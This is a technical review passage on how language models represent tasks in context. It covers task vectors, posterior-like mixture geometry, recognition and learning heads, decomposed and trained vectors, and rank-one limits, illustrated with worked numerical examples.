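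$$\theta_k = \lim_{t\to\infty}\big(\mathbb{E}[h_t \mid k] - \mathbb{E}[h_t]\big)$$

This is the average hidden state for the task after a long context, minus the average over all tasks. With a shorter context, they expect

$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_k \beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t}$$

where $\mu_t$ is the overall average, $\nu_{s_t}$ depends on the current token, and the weights $\beta_{t,k}$ are non-negative and sum to one. If the model infers the task optimally, these weights should equal the posterior.

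In the two-chain example, the steady and restless vectors are exact opposites, because subtracting the overall average makes the task vectors sum to zero. After A A B B B, the weights are 0.73 for steady and 0.27 for restless, so the task part of the hidden state is $0.46\,\theta_{\text{steady}}$. With more evidence for the steady chain, the task part would approach $\theta_{\text{steady}}$.

The researchers trained models on three tasks of each kind, so the three task vectors formed the corners of a triangle. As the context grew, the hidden states moved towards the correct task's corner, and their weights on the three corners closely tracked the exact posterior. The fit was poorer in the last layers, especially for Markov chains. There, about half of the variation associated with tasks and tokens came from specific task-token combinations, which a sum of separate task and token vectors can't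 capture. This makes sense if those layers are already applying the task to the current state.

To check that the model uses these weights, Yan and colleagues replaced the task part of the hidden state with randomly chosen mixtures. The model's outputs moved towards the predictions for those mixtures. For Markov chains, the gap between the outputs and these predictions, measured by KL divergence, fell from 0.23 to 0.06. When they assigned the task vectors to the wrong corners of the triangle, the gap was still 0.14–0.20, so the result depends on the individual vectors, not just on the plane that contains them.

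This description fails for a fourth kind of data. The researchers hid a balanced string of brackets, such as "(()())", among random tokens and used the string as the task. At positions where the model had to match a bracket with a distant partner, the task and the last few brackets explained almost none of the variation in the hidden state. The model kept track of the whole bracket history. A stable task vector needs data that the model can summarise compactly, and it is unclear how much natural text meets that condition.

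### Tasks outside the training set

A mixture of known tasks can't represent every new task. Three task vectors that sum to zero span only a plane, but a six-sided die has five independent probabilities. A model that predicts well for any die must therefore use directions outside that plane.

Yan and colleagues trained models on three common tasks, which made up 90% of the data, and a varying number of rare ones. When there were few rare tasks, the hidden states for completely new tasks lay partly within the plane of the common task vectors, but when there were many, they were almost perpendicular to it. Random directions in a large space are also nearly perpendicular, so the angle alone is weak evidence. The researchers therefore suppressed the directions within the plane and those perpendicular to it separately, and measured how much each change hurt the model's performance.

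| Kind of task | Task-vector directions suppressed: common tasks | Task-vector directions suppressed: new tasks | Perpendicular directions suppressed: common tasks | Perpendicular directions suppressed: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | almost 100% |
| Linear regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Each figure is the increase in loss as a share of the reduction that the context had provided, so 100% means the examples no longer help. A figure above 100% means the model did worse than it would have without context. Suppressing random perpendicular directions raised the loss by only 2–3% of that reduction. The perpendicular directions that matter for new tasks carry statistics of the context, such as how often each face of the die has come up.

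A single model can contain separate mechanisms for recognising familiar tasks and for learning new ones. A vector averaged over prompts for a familiar task would capture only the first mechanism. Yan and colleagues attribute the shift towards the second to the shrinking amount of data per rare task, because the shift disappeared when they kept that amount fixed but was only delayed when they made the model wider. Gibson and colleagues attribute more to model capacity, but only at their much higher second threshold, so the two results may describe different ranges.

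### Prompts that mix tasks

A prompt that mixes examples of several tasks is a useful test because no single task fits all the examples. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3 70B prompts with equal numbers of additions answered in digits, English, French and Spanish. For the query "91 + 83", the model assigned a probability of 52% to the answer in digits and 11–22% to the answer in words in each of the three languages.

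They then extracted task vectors from mixed prompts in Llama-3 8B. When a prompt mixed two tasks, its vector lay roughly on the line between the vectors for the separate tasks, and changing the proportions moved it along that line. They projected the vectors onto two axes chosen to separate the tasks, so this result leaves out any differences in other directions.

Patching a weighted average of two task vectors into a prompt without examples also made the model give probability to both answers. But the model gave more probability to irrelevant tokens than it did with a mixed prompt, and the answers followed the weights less closely. Xiong and colleagues conclude that combining vectors is enough to produce the effect but doesn't fully explain it.

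Their results also complicate the idea that the weights are a posterior over tasks. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 to return one character from an eight-character string, and each training prompt contained only one task. When a test prompt mixed examples of "return the second character" and "return the sixth", the output probabilities roughly followed the proportions of the examples.

A posterior that assumes one task per prompt would favor one task much more strongly. Suppose that 12 examples fit one task and 8 fit another, and that each example is 99 times more likely under its own task. The four extra examples then put the odds at $99^4$, or about 96 million to one. Weighting each task by its share of the examples gives 60% and 40%, which is closer to what GPT-2 did. Xiong and colleagues prove that a seven-layer transformer can do this by identifying the task behind each example, averaging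 the results at the last position and weighting the answers by that average.

Averaging can therefore support either a vote or a posterior, depending on what each example contributes and how later layers use the average. Both come to favour the right answer on prompts with one task, so prompts that mix tasks are better for telling them apart.

### What circuits in pretrained models show

Bakalova and colleagues found the closest match to the Markov circuit in a pretrained model, Gemma-2 2B. Information moves between demonstrations mostly in the lower half of the layers, and from the answer tokens to the final separator mainly in the middle and upper layers. The attention heads that produce function vectors largely belong to this second step. The model thus first builds a representation of each demonstration and later combines these local task vectors, as the small model does with its pair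 embeddings.

The connections between demonstrations have no counterpart in the Markov circuit, which encodes each pair separately. They run mostly from one input to the next and from one answer to the next. This is closer to the running update that Yang and colleagues' attention patterns suggest. The connections are especially important when examples could fit more than one task, presumably because an earlier example can clarify a later one. The connections that the researchers selected in the 2B model also preserved at least 90% of accuracy in the 9B and 27B versions with ten demonstrations.

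These experiments show which tokens exchange information and which attention heads carry it, but not what the feed-forward networks compute at each demonstration, a step that is essential in the Markov model. They also do not test whether Gemma's final separator holds a posterior, a vote or some other summary.

Yan and colleagues looked for the mixture geometry in 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using word tasks such as translation and antonyms. As demonstrations accumulated, hidden states in the middle layers moved towards the vector for the correct task. When they added an unnatural change to the input or answer, the states stayed nearly perpendicular to the familiar task vectors. Gemma-3-4B did not show the usual peak in the middle layers.

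In another test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read statements by one of three personas. The weight on the correct persona rose from one third with no statements to 0.95 with 128 statements. This resembles a posterior, but nobody can calculate the exact one because a pretrained model's possible tasks and their starting probabilities are unknown. The researchers also didn't intervene on these hidden states, so it is unclear whether the model uses this geometry.

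Gibson and colleagues write that no one has found a circuit in large language models that implements this kind of task representation. The Gemma-2 study describes part of one by tracing how information reaches the heads that write the function vector. To complete the circuit, researchers would need to identify what each demonstration contributes and show that combining those contributions reproduces the vector.

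## How do the later layers turn the task vector into an answer?

Once the final separator holds information about the task, the remaining layers have to combine that information with the query. For a film review, they have to limit the answer to "positive" or "negative" and select the right one. Most research on this stage uses classification, because a short list of possible answers lets researchers measure the two steps separately.

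### Recognising a task and learning one

Suppose that the demonstrations pair film reviews with "positive" and "negative". A model that met many such reviews in pretraining could work out from the reviews and labels alone that the task is sentiment classification, and then judge the query by what it already knows. It wouldn't matter which label followed which review. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call this task recognition and define it by

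$$p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

The right-hand side contains the inputs and the labels but not how they pair up. Task learning means using the pairs to learn a mapping that the model didn't already have. Pan and colleagues separated task recognition from task learning by changing the labels in the demonstrations.

| Labels | Label after "A warm, funny film" | What the model can use |
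|---|---|---|
| True | "positive" | Recognition and learning |
| Random | "positive" or "negative", by chance | Recognition only |
| Abstract | "0" or "1", consistently within a prompt | Mainly learning |

For the abstract labels, they drew a new assignment for every prompt, because models already associate "0" with negative reviews.

They tested 16 classification datasets on GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat as models grew or received more examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model beat chance by about ten percentage points with eight examples. With abstract labels, small models gained little from extra examples, but the largest improved steeply. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with true ones.

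Neither setting perfectly isolates the ability it is meant to measure. When the labels are random, a model that can learn from the pairs can learn a wrong mapping, which may lower the accuracy of large models. When the labels are abstract, a model might work out that "0" stands for "negative" and then rely on its existing knowledge of sentiment. Pan and colleagues accept that this could count as an advanced form of recognition.

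This distinction concerns which information in the demonstrations the model uses, whereas task inference and task execution are stages of its computation. The early layers might recognise a familiar task or learn a new one, and the later layers have to carry out the task in either case. Gibson and colleagues use "task recognition head" to mean a whole circuit that forms a task vector, not one of the attention heads for recognition described below.

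### Two labels in a plane

A word's score, or logit, is the dot product of the final hidden state and that word's row of $W_U$, called its *output vector*. Suppose hidden states had only two dimensions, with output vectors (2, 1) for "positive" and (2, −1) for "negative". A hidden state of (3, 0.5) would give "positive" a logit of $2 \times 3 + 1 \times 0.5 = 6.5$.

| Change | Hidden state | "positive" | "negative" | Difference |
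|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 0.5) | 6.5 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Add (1, 0) | (4, 0.5) | 8.5 | 7.5 | 1 |
| Add (0, 1) | (3, 1.5) | 7.5 | 4.5 | 3 |

Adding (1, 0) raises the scores of both labels equally, and adding (0, 1) widens the lead of "positive" over "negative". Suppose the word "the" scores 8 because of other dimensions, which neither change affects. Without either change, the model outputs "the". Adding (1, 0) makes it output "positive", but after adding (0, 1) it still outputs "the".

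To classify reviews, the model needs a large enough first coordinate and a second coordinate with the right sign. A fixed task vector could supply the first coordinate, which can be the same for every review, but the second has to depend on the review.

### Separability and alignment

A model's hidden states can distinguish positive reviews from negative ones without leading the model to output the correct label. *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures two properties of hidden states. (This is Haolin Yang, not the Yang of the regression experiments in the previous section.) *Separability* is how well a flat boundary can divide the hidden states of positive reviews from those of negative ones. *Alignment* is how well the hidden states match the directions of the output vectors.

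If the states for good and bad reviews differed only in a third coordinate that is zero in both output vectors, they would be perfectly separable, but the model would still give both labels the same score.

For a direction $u$, let $S(u)$ be the share of hidden states that fall on the correct side of a boundary at right angles to $u$. The model prefers "positive" to "negative" when $(E_{\text{pos}} - E_{\text{neg}}) \cdot h > 0$, where $E$ denotes an output vector. That is itself a boundary, so it can't do better than the best one:

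$$\text{accuracy} \le \max_u S(u)$$

The two sides are equal when one of the labels always outscores every other word and the best boundary's direction matches the difference between the labels' output vectors. The researchers estimated separability with a probe, and measured alignment with the logit lens and the amount of variation along the label difference.

In Llama-2 70B, separability rises through the early layers and levels off. Alignment stays low at first and then increases sharply, at about layer 21 of 80 on film reviews. The main directions of variation decode to irrelevant words at layer 20, but "negative" is the second most likely word at layer 21. Most later layers preserve label-related directions and remove others, though the last few partly reverse this.

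Without demonstrations, separability was almost as high, yet accuracy was about 80 percentage points lower. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 4 to 24 hardly changed separability but steadily improved alignment. The model can therefore tell good reviews from bad ones without examples, and the demonstrations mainly help it express the difference in the right words. (This is separation between answers within a task, whereas Jiang and colleagues' measure compares whole tasks.)

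Yang and colleagues then set selected attention heads to zero. Previous-token heads attend to the token just before the current one, and induction heads here attend to the labels after earlier separators.

| Heads removed | Accuracy | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.57% | |
| Random 10% | 79.13% | Negligible |
| Top 10% of previous-token heads | 33.11% | Lower separability |
| Top 10% of induction heads | 2.50% | Lower alignment |

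Guessing among the labels would give far more than 2.5%, so without its induction heads the model must usually have answered with words that weren't labels. The evidence about previous-token heads is a little weaker, because most of them are in early layers, where damage affects all later layers, and the random heads did not come from matching layers.

### Heads for the label set and heads for the choice

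In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) looked for attention heads that specialise in each ability. They define both more narrowly than Pan and colleagues do. Recognition means identifying the set of labels, and learning means choosing the correct one. If a model is given examples with random labels but still calls a good film "positive", it shows only recognition by Pan and colleagues' definitions, but both abilities by the narrower ones.

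Let $a$ be what a head adds to the hidden state at the final token, and let $P$ project a vector onto the *label subspace*, the set of all combinations of the labels' output vectors. With $y^*$ as the correct label, each head gets two scores:

$$\text{recognition} = \|Pa\|, \qquad \text{learning} = \frac{\text{average over } y' \neq y^* \text{ of } a \cdot (E_{y^*} - E_{y'})}{\|Pa\|}$$

In the two-dimensional example, a head that adds (1, 0) scores 1 for recognition and 0 for learning. A head that adds (0, 1) to a positive review scores 1 for recognition and 2 for learning. The recognition score is the same whether a head raises both labels or favors one over the other. It is also 1 for a head that lowers both labels by adding (−1, 0). The learning score measures direction but not strength, so a tiny addition of (0, 0.01) still scores 2. Researchers can use these scores to choose which heads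 to study, but they need interventions to find out what those heads do.

In Llama-3-8B, the researchers took the top 3% of heads by each score, about 30 heads per group. The recognition heads attended more to labels in the demonstrations, while the learning heads attended mostly to the query. Recognition heads were deeper in the network than learning heads, so there isn't an early recognition stage followed by a learning stage. Induction heads overlapped much more with the recognition group than with the learning group.

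Removing the recognition heads cut the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy fell sharply as well. Removing the learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30 percentage points but the share of valid labels by only about 10. The model still usually answered with a valid label, but it became much worse at choosing the right one.

The researchers also scrambled the letters of each demonstration's text. Removing the learning heads then had little effect, but removing the recognition heads still severely hurt performance. They take this as evidence that the two groups of heads are independent. But if scrambling had already reduced the model to guessing between labels, the learning heads would have had nothing to contribute, whatever their normal role.

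When they replaced "positive" and "negative" with "1" and "0", removing the recognition heads had little effect. They explain that the heads they had identified served the old labels. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their finding that recognition heads overlap across tasks more than learning heads do. If these heads copied whatever labels the prompt contained, removing them should also have had a large effect with "0" and "1".

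### What a fixed vector can add

Yang, Cho and Inoue also made a task vector from each group of heads by summing the group's outputs over many prompts with demonstrations. They then added each vector to prompts without demonstrations. The vector from the recognition heads raised accuracy to roughly that of ordinary in-context learning, while the vector from the learning heads helped less.

They point out that classification accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that are valid labels, which favours recognition. Summing the outputs may also favour recognition, because if a learning head adds (0, 1) for positive reviews and (0, −1) for negative ones, its outputs cancel over a balanced set. A fixed vector can't make a choice that changes with the query, but it often doesn't have to, because the hidden states for positive and negative reviews are already separable without demonstrations.

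The order reversed when the task was to write a short positive or negative film review. A language model rated the reviews for sentiment and coherence, and the vector from the learning heads gave the best results. Raising the scores of a few words is much less useful when there is no short list of answers.

Adding the recognition heads' outputs to an earlier hidden state from the same prompt moved the state closer to the label subspace. Adding the learning heads' outputs barely changed that distance but turned the state towards the correct label within the subspace. In the example, adding (0, 1) turns (3, 0.5) into (3, 1.5), which points in the same direction as the output vector for "positive", (2, 1). The addition also makes the state slightly longer, so it isn't a pure rotation.

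Arbitrary labels require a different method, in which the label-matching heads of Gao and Gao perform the roles of both groups, reading the labels and choosing between them. Their choice depends on an earlier signal that some label has occurred more than once. Without it, the heads mostly attend to the start of the prompt and favour neither label. About two dozen other heads make the model less likely to choose the most recent label, and removing them biases the model towards it.

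These heads retrieve the answer from the demonstrations, so masking the demonstrations before the retrieval should make the model fail, even if it has already identified what kind of sentence the query is.

### Splitting a task vector into parts

If recognition and learning correspond to different directions, researchers should be able to adjust them separately within one task vector. Horiba, Cho and Yakoh (2026), in *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components*, tried this. For each of 256 queries, they subtracted the final hidden state of a bare prompt from that of a prompt with an instruction or demonstrations. The average difference was the task vector $v$, which they split into three parts:

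$$v = v_{\text{TR}} + v_{\text{TL}} + v_{\perp}$$

For two labels, the recognition part $v_{\text{TR}}$ lies along the sum of their output vectors, and the learning part $v_{\text{TL}}$ lies along their difference. The residual $v_{\perp}$ is everything else. In the example, the sum is (4, 0) and the difference is (0, 2). If we add a third coordinate that neither label uses, a task vector of (1.5, 0.4, 2) splits into $v_{\text{TR}}$ = (1.5, 0, 0), $v_{\text{TL}}$ = (0, 0.4, 0) and $v_{\perp}$ = (0, 0, 2).

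The example is simpler than most because its two output vectors have the same length. When the lengths differ, the sum and difference aren't at right angles, and adding the sum doesn't raise both labels' scores equally. Horiba and colleagues therefore fit the two parts jointly when there are two labels. At intermediate layers, they also weight each error by how much it would change the label probabilities. This weighting ignores what the remaining layers do to the vector.

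They tested the parts separately on two datasets with two labels each, using these measures:

$$M_{\text{TR}} = \log \sum_{j \in \text{labels}} e^{z_j} - \log \sum_{k \notin \text{labels}} e^{z_k}, \qquad M_{\text{TL}} = z_{\text{correct}} - z_{\text{incorrect}}$$

Here $z$ is a word's logit. Adding the recognition part changed the model's preference for the labels over other words ($M_{\text{TR}}$) but hardly changed the gap between the labels ($M_{\text{TL}}$). The learning part changed both, and the example shows why. If "the" is the only other word, adding (0, 1) for a positive review raises $M_{\text{TL}}$ from 1 to 3. It also raises $M_{\text{TR}}$ from −1.19 to −0.45, because the score of "positive" increases.

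A larger recognition part didn't always increase the preference for the labels. The researchers therefore searched for good values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ between 0 and 2 in

$$u = \alpha\, v_{\text{TR}} + \beta\, v_{\text{TL}} + v_{\perp}$$

They rescaled $u$ to the length of the hidden state before adding it, so strengthening one part weakens the others. They searched 42 settings at each layer. The table shows accuracy on 500 new examples per dataset, before and after adjustment.

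| Model | Dataset | Vector from an instruction | Vector from demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Film reviews | 11.2% → 79.6% | 80.4% → 82.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Subjective or objective | 48.8% → 67.8% | 48.8% → 67.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Financial sentiment | 13.0% → 56.8% | 60.4% → 63.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | News topics | 0.0% → 50.6% | 59.0% → 63.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Film reviews | 0.4% → 84.2% | 69.8% → 85.0% |
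| Llama-3.1-8B | Subjective or objective | 55.2% → 61.6% | 58.4% → 64.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Financial sentiment | 45.2% → 63.0% | 61.0% → 62.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | News topics | 14.8% → 65.8% | 57.6% → 67.6% |

The average gain is about 43 percentage points for instruction vectors but only 8 for demonstration vectors. The 43-point figure probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers chose the layer where the adjusted vector did best and tested the original vector at that same layer. For film reviews in the 8B model, that was the last layer. The original instruction vector scored 0.4% there, but it might have scored much higher at another layer.

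Their control with random directions avoids this problem by using the layer where the original vector worked best. They split the same task vector along two random directions and ran the same search. This also improved accuracy, so the label directions aren't the only useful ones. The label directions gave clearly larger gains than random ones for instruction vectors, but their advantage was smaller for demonstration vectors. With demonstration vectors, random directions helped more when they could overlap with the recognition and learning parts, so some of their benefit may have come from that overlap.

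For instruction vectors in the 1B model, accuracy was often high when the recognition part was large and the learning part was small. Horiba and colleagues suggest that the correct label may already outrank the other label and need only outrank the remaining words. But a fixed learning part also pushes every query towards the same label. If a negative review has the state (3, −0.1), adding (0, 0.4) changes the preference from "negative", which is correct, to "positive". Shrinking the learning part could therefore improve accuracy simply by removing this bias.

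On Japanese financial statements that imply a commitment or refusal, the method improved the 1B model in later layers but gave the 8B model little or no benefit. The researchers caution that controlling label scores doesn't prove they have isolated recognition and learning.

### Training a vector directly

An extracted vector may work badly because the model stored the task poorly, or because the later layers can't use a single vector. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, separated these possibilities by training a vector instead. They kept the model's weights fixed, added a vector $\theta$ to a hidden state in a prompt without demonstrations, and adjusted $\theta$ by gradient descent to minimise

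$$-\log p(y \mid x, \theta)$$

where $y$ is the correct answer to the query $x$. They tested naming capitals, giving a word's capitalised first letter, giving antonyms and four classification tasks. The table shows average accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B, with "extracted" meaning a vector taken from a hidden state as Hendel and colleagues did.

| Where the vector goes | Extracted | Function vector | Trained |
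|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, layer 16 | 37.80% | 37.30% | 83.49% |
| Fourth token, layer 16 | 2.16% | 2.68% | 78.39% |
| Last five tokens, layer 16 | 17.97% | 31.88% | 86.43% |
| Last token, every fourth layer | 19.18% | 6.05% | 82.44% |
| Last five tokens, every fourth layer | 18.15% | 0.38% | 51.39% |
| Last token, layer 16, with eight demonstrations | 56.12% | 74.78% | 84.61% |

Eight demonstrations without any added vector gave slightly under 80%. The trained vector did better, but it was also trained with far more data. For antonyms, training used 240 examples, plus another 160 to decide when to stop. Training $\theta$ is a form of fine-tuning with 4,096 adjustable numbers, so its success shows what the later layers can do with a vector but doesn't show what they receive from demonstrations.

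The contents of a trained vector depend heavily on the labels. SNLI is a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. When the researchers applied a vector trained on SNLI to the other tasks, it scored 46.21% on RTE, a similar dataset with the same "true" and "false" labels, and at most 1.30% on the rest. Guessing between two labels gives about 50%, so even on RTE the vector may have supplied only the words to answer with.

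However, vectors for related language tasks can combine. Adding an English-to-French vector to a masculine-to-feminine vector helped the model turn "actor" into "actrice". The model was much more accurate than with either the bare prompt or the prompt with demonstrations.

### From the trained vector to the output

When a later attention head attends to the token with the added vector, it reads $\theta$ along with the rest of the hidden state. Ignoring normalisation, this adds

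$$c\, W_O W_V\, \theta$$

to the head's output, where $c$ is the attention weight and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the matrices that determine what the head copies and how it writes it back.

Suppose that $\theta$ is (0, 0, 1) and the two labels' output vectors are (2, 1, 0) and (2, −1, 0). $\theta$ doesn't directly affect either label's logit. But if an attention head's matrices move the third coordinate to the first and its attention weight is 0.5, the head adds (0.5, 0, 0) and raises both logits by 1. A vector can affect the output in this way even when the logit lens shows nothing useful, and Horiba and colleagues' residual could matter for the same reason.

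To test whether attention heads account for the effect, Yang and colleagues computed $W_O W_V \theta$ for every head after the injection layer, added the results and rescaled the sum to the length of $\theta$. They injected this vector in place of $\theta$ and also restored $\theta$ at the final layer. The reconstruction recovered much of the gain in accuracy, whereas a similar one from the feed-forward networks recovered much less. It is only a rough model of the normal computation because it gives every head the same weight and puts all their effects at one layer.

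Removing the 10% of heads with the greatest estimated influence on the correct answer also did far more damage than removing random heads. Many of these heads were just after the injection layer, and another group was near the end of the network. They attended more to the last few tokens than random heads did, which they would need to do to read a vector there.

The later layers' combined effect on the vector was close to linear. The researchers added slightly different versions of $\theta$ to film-review prompts and fitted a matrix $W$ so that $W\theta$ predicted the change in the final hidden state. They used $W$ to construct a new vector that should raise the scores of both "positive" and "negative". At most layers, this vector worked about as well as the trained one.

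The fit covers only variations around one vector, so it doesn't show that the layers are linear in general. The new vector contains nothing about which reviews are good, yet raising both labels was enough to make the model classify reviews. The choice between labels must therefore have come from the model's own processing of the query.

A matrix such as $W$ can be split into a rotation and a stretch. For vectors added in early layers, the rotation was large, and it turned vectors that decoded to random words into vectors that decoded to task-related words. Vectors added in later layers already pointed towards the labels, so the remaining layers mostly changed their length.

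### Is there still a special layer?

Extracted vectors work poorly beyond a certain depth. Trained vectors also became less accurate with depth, but they still had a clear effect in late layers, which suggests that those layers can use a task vector. Yang and colleagues argue that this result challenges the idea of a critical depth.

The success of late vectors on classification tasks counts against a strict cut-off, but these vectors may need to do less. A vector near the end can directly favor the set of labels, while information already in the query's hidden state determines which label the model picks. No fixed vector can favor the right capital for every country, so a late vector can't replace the layers that look up the capital. This may partly explain why accuracy declines with depth.

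A vector trained for the first layer gave 92.89% accuracy on film reviews, so the layers that follow can use a task vector supplied that early. A vector extracted from the first layer fails because it doesn't yet contain the task.

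## Why does one vector suffice for some tasks and fail for others?

With a task vector extracted at the best layer, a model does some tasks almost as well as with the full prompt, and others no better than with a prompt that has no examples. To find out how common the failures are, Tikhonov and colleagues built QuiteAFew, a dataset of 3,096 tasks with 30 input-output pairs each. They started from Alpaca, a collection of instructions for training language models, and used another model to discard instructions that didn't allow 30 different inputs with checkable answers. The remaining tasks range from classifying a topic to adding hyperbole to a sentence. Many have no single right answer, so a language model scored each output from 0 to 10 for format and for correctness.

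In Llama-3-8B, the average correctness score stayed below 3 even at layer 15, where patching worked best. In Qwen-3-8B, which Tikhonov and colleagues added in the published version, the best layer was 24 of 36. Scores rose sharply at the best layer for instructions beginning with "convert", "classify" or "analyze", but hardly changed across layers for those beginning with "edit" or "describe".

The first word is a crude way to group tasks, though. The patched model correctly classified "World Cup football results" as sports but failed to label each item in "Banana, Pen, Shark". It only repeated the three words in different orders, whereas the full prompt produced "Banana: Fruit" and so on. Scores were consistently higher for format than for correctness, so the vectors often conveyed what kind of answer to give but not enough to get it right.

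A single vector might fail because the model uses task vectors in a way that works only for simple mappings, because it hasn't identified the task well enough to store it, or because it stores different parts of the task at different tokens. Measuring accuracy with the full prompt helps narrow down the cause, since a vector is unlikely to convey a task that the model can't do even with all the demonstrations.

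### A blend of demonstrations

In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong and colleagues propose that a patched task vector acts as a single demonstration. Its input and output are weighted sums of the original inputs and outputs:

$$x_{\text{tv}} = \sum_i \beta_i x_i, \qquad y_{\text{tv}} = \sum_i \beta_i y_i$$

The 2026 conference version of *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* states this more loosely, calling the vector a "representative demonstration" distilled from the original demonstrations.

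The proposal comes from an analysis of transformers with linear attention, which omits the step that turns attention scores into weights summing to one. Each prompt has its own random matrix $W$, and every answer is $y = Wx$. In the solution the researchers describe, the first layer joins each input to its output and writes a weighted sum of the demonstrations at each arrow. The later layers use all of these tokens as demonstrations to estimate $W$ by a form of gradient descent.

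The theorem behind this relies on strong assumptions. The inputs are normally distributed with covariance $\Sigma$, and the rows of $W$ are normally distributed with covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$. Inputs and outputs occupy separate dimensions, the arrows are blank tokens, and the weight matrices keep information about inputs, outputs and positions separate. Under these assumptions, some weights with the structure above bring the gradient of the training loss arbitrarily close to zero. Training could therefore settle on such weights, but the theorem doesn't show that it must. The models the researchers trained did learn weights with the predicted pattern.

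The blends gave these models no advantage, since models trained on prompts without arrows predicted equally well. Dong and colleagues show that blends become useful when training randomly drops tokens, because they preserve information from the lost demonstrations. In their theory, later demonstrations then get more weight if tokens can attend only to earlier ones. They also altered one demonstration at a time in a language model's prompt and found that changes to later demonstrations tended to affect the task vector more.

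### The rank-one limit

Ignoring a constant factor, a one-layer linear model answers the query $x$ with

$$\hat y = \Big(\sum_i y_i x_i^\top\Big)\, x$$

so each demonstration contributes a matrix $y_i x_i^\top$. Suppose the task is to copy the input, and the possible inputs are $e_1 = (1, 0)$ and $e_2 = (0, 1)$. A single demonstration of $e_1$ gives

$$e_1 e_1^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

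This matrix sends $e_1$ to itself but sends $e_2$ to zero. A separate demonstration of $e_2$ adds $e_2 e_2^\top$, and the sum is the identity matrix, which copies both inputs correctly. But if we blend the two demonstrations into one pair, with $e_1 + e_2$ as both input and output, we get

$$(e_1 + e_2)(e_1 + e_2)^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Now the model answers $e_1 + e_2$ to either query, because the product, when multiplied out, contains not only the correct pairings, $e_1 e_1^\top$ and $e_2 e_2^\top$, but also the mismatched ones, $e_1 e_2^\top$ and $e_2 e_1^\top$. Changing the weights in the blend can't fix this. A matrix made from one pair has *rank one*, so every answer is a multiple of the same vector.

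Dong and colleagues apply this limit to *bijection tasks*, which combine a mapping with its inverse. In "a → A, B → b, c → C", the model must switch the case of each letter. They prove that a rank-one matrix can send $x$ to $y$ and $y$ back to $x$ only if $y = x$ or $y = -x$. Both $x$ and $y$ are outputs of the matrix, so they are multiples of the same vector, and $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying the matrix twice multiplies $x$ by $c^2$ and must return $x$, so $c$ is 1 or −1.

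### Switching case in a language model

The researchers tested the prediction in LLaMA 7B with ten demonstrations. The table gives some of their accuracies.

| Task | Patched, forward only | Patched, reverse only | Both directions, with demonstrations | Both directions, patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase to uppercase | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| English to Spanish | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
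| Present to "-ing" form | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Present to past | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Singular to plural | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Copying a letter | – | – | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Antonyms | – | – | 0.83 | 0.73 |

A single vector works well for a task that runs in one direction, but poorly for most tasks that mix both directions. When the task mixes letter cases, the patched model can give the right letter but can't determine which case to use. For some other mixtures, the vector explains only part of the failure, because the model also struggles when it sees the demonstrations themselves. With demonstrations, LLaMA 7B scores at least 98% on each direction between present and past tense, but only 52% when a prompt mixes them.

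Dong and colleagues treat copying ($y = x$) and antonyms ($y = -x$) as the two exceptions their proof allows. But the proof considers only one pair of words at a time, and a task needs one matrix that works for every input. As the example with $e_1$ and $e_2$ shows, a rank-one matrix can't copy two unrelated inputs, let alone 26 letters. Naming capitals should be impossible too, because the vectors for "Berlin" and "Tokyo" aren't multiples of the same vector. Task vectors do both tasks well, so the rank-one limit can't literally apply to language models. Their later layers can already copy letters and name capitals, and the vector only has to select the task.

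The exceptions are copying and finding an antonym. Each is the same operation in both directions, so the model never has to choose between two operations.

The failure on letter case might come from how the researchers extract the vector. If the dummy query is "d", the hidden state they save at the arrow may already encode "capitalize". That vector would be right for lowercase queries and wrong for uppercase ones, giving about 50% accuracy overall. One could test this by using only lowercase dummy queries and scoring lowercase and uppercase test queries separately. High accuracy on lowercase queries and low accuracy on uppercase ones would mean that the dummy query had set the direction of the case change. Similar accuracy on both would suggest that the vector blends the two directions, like the vectors that Xiong and colleagues extracted from mixed prompts.

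### Using several vectors

If a task vector is equivalent to one demonstration, it should help about as much as one demonstration. It did in the linear models, but in Llama-13B it helped more. Across five task categories, patching the vector into a bare prompt gave 72.3% accuracy on average, close to the 72.9% from two demonstrations. On grammar tasks, patching gave 85%, compared with 56% from one demonstration and 77% from two. This fits the looser idea that the vector acts as a representative demonstration, since a summary of ten examples could well be more informative than one example chosen at random.

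Dong and colleagues also tried patching several vectors at once. They kept a few demonstrations in the prompt and replaced the hidden state at every arrow, including the final separator, with a vector from a different ten-example prompt. For bijection tasks with four demonstrations, accuracy was 67.2% without patching, 70.4% with one vector and 72.5% with five.

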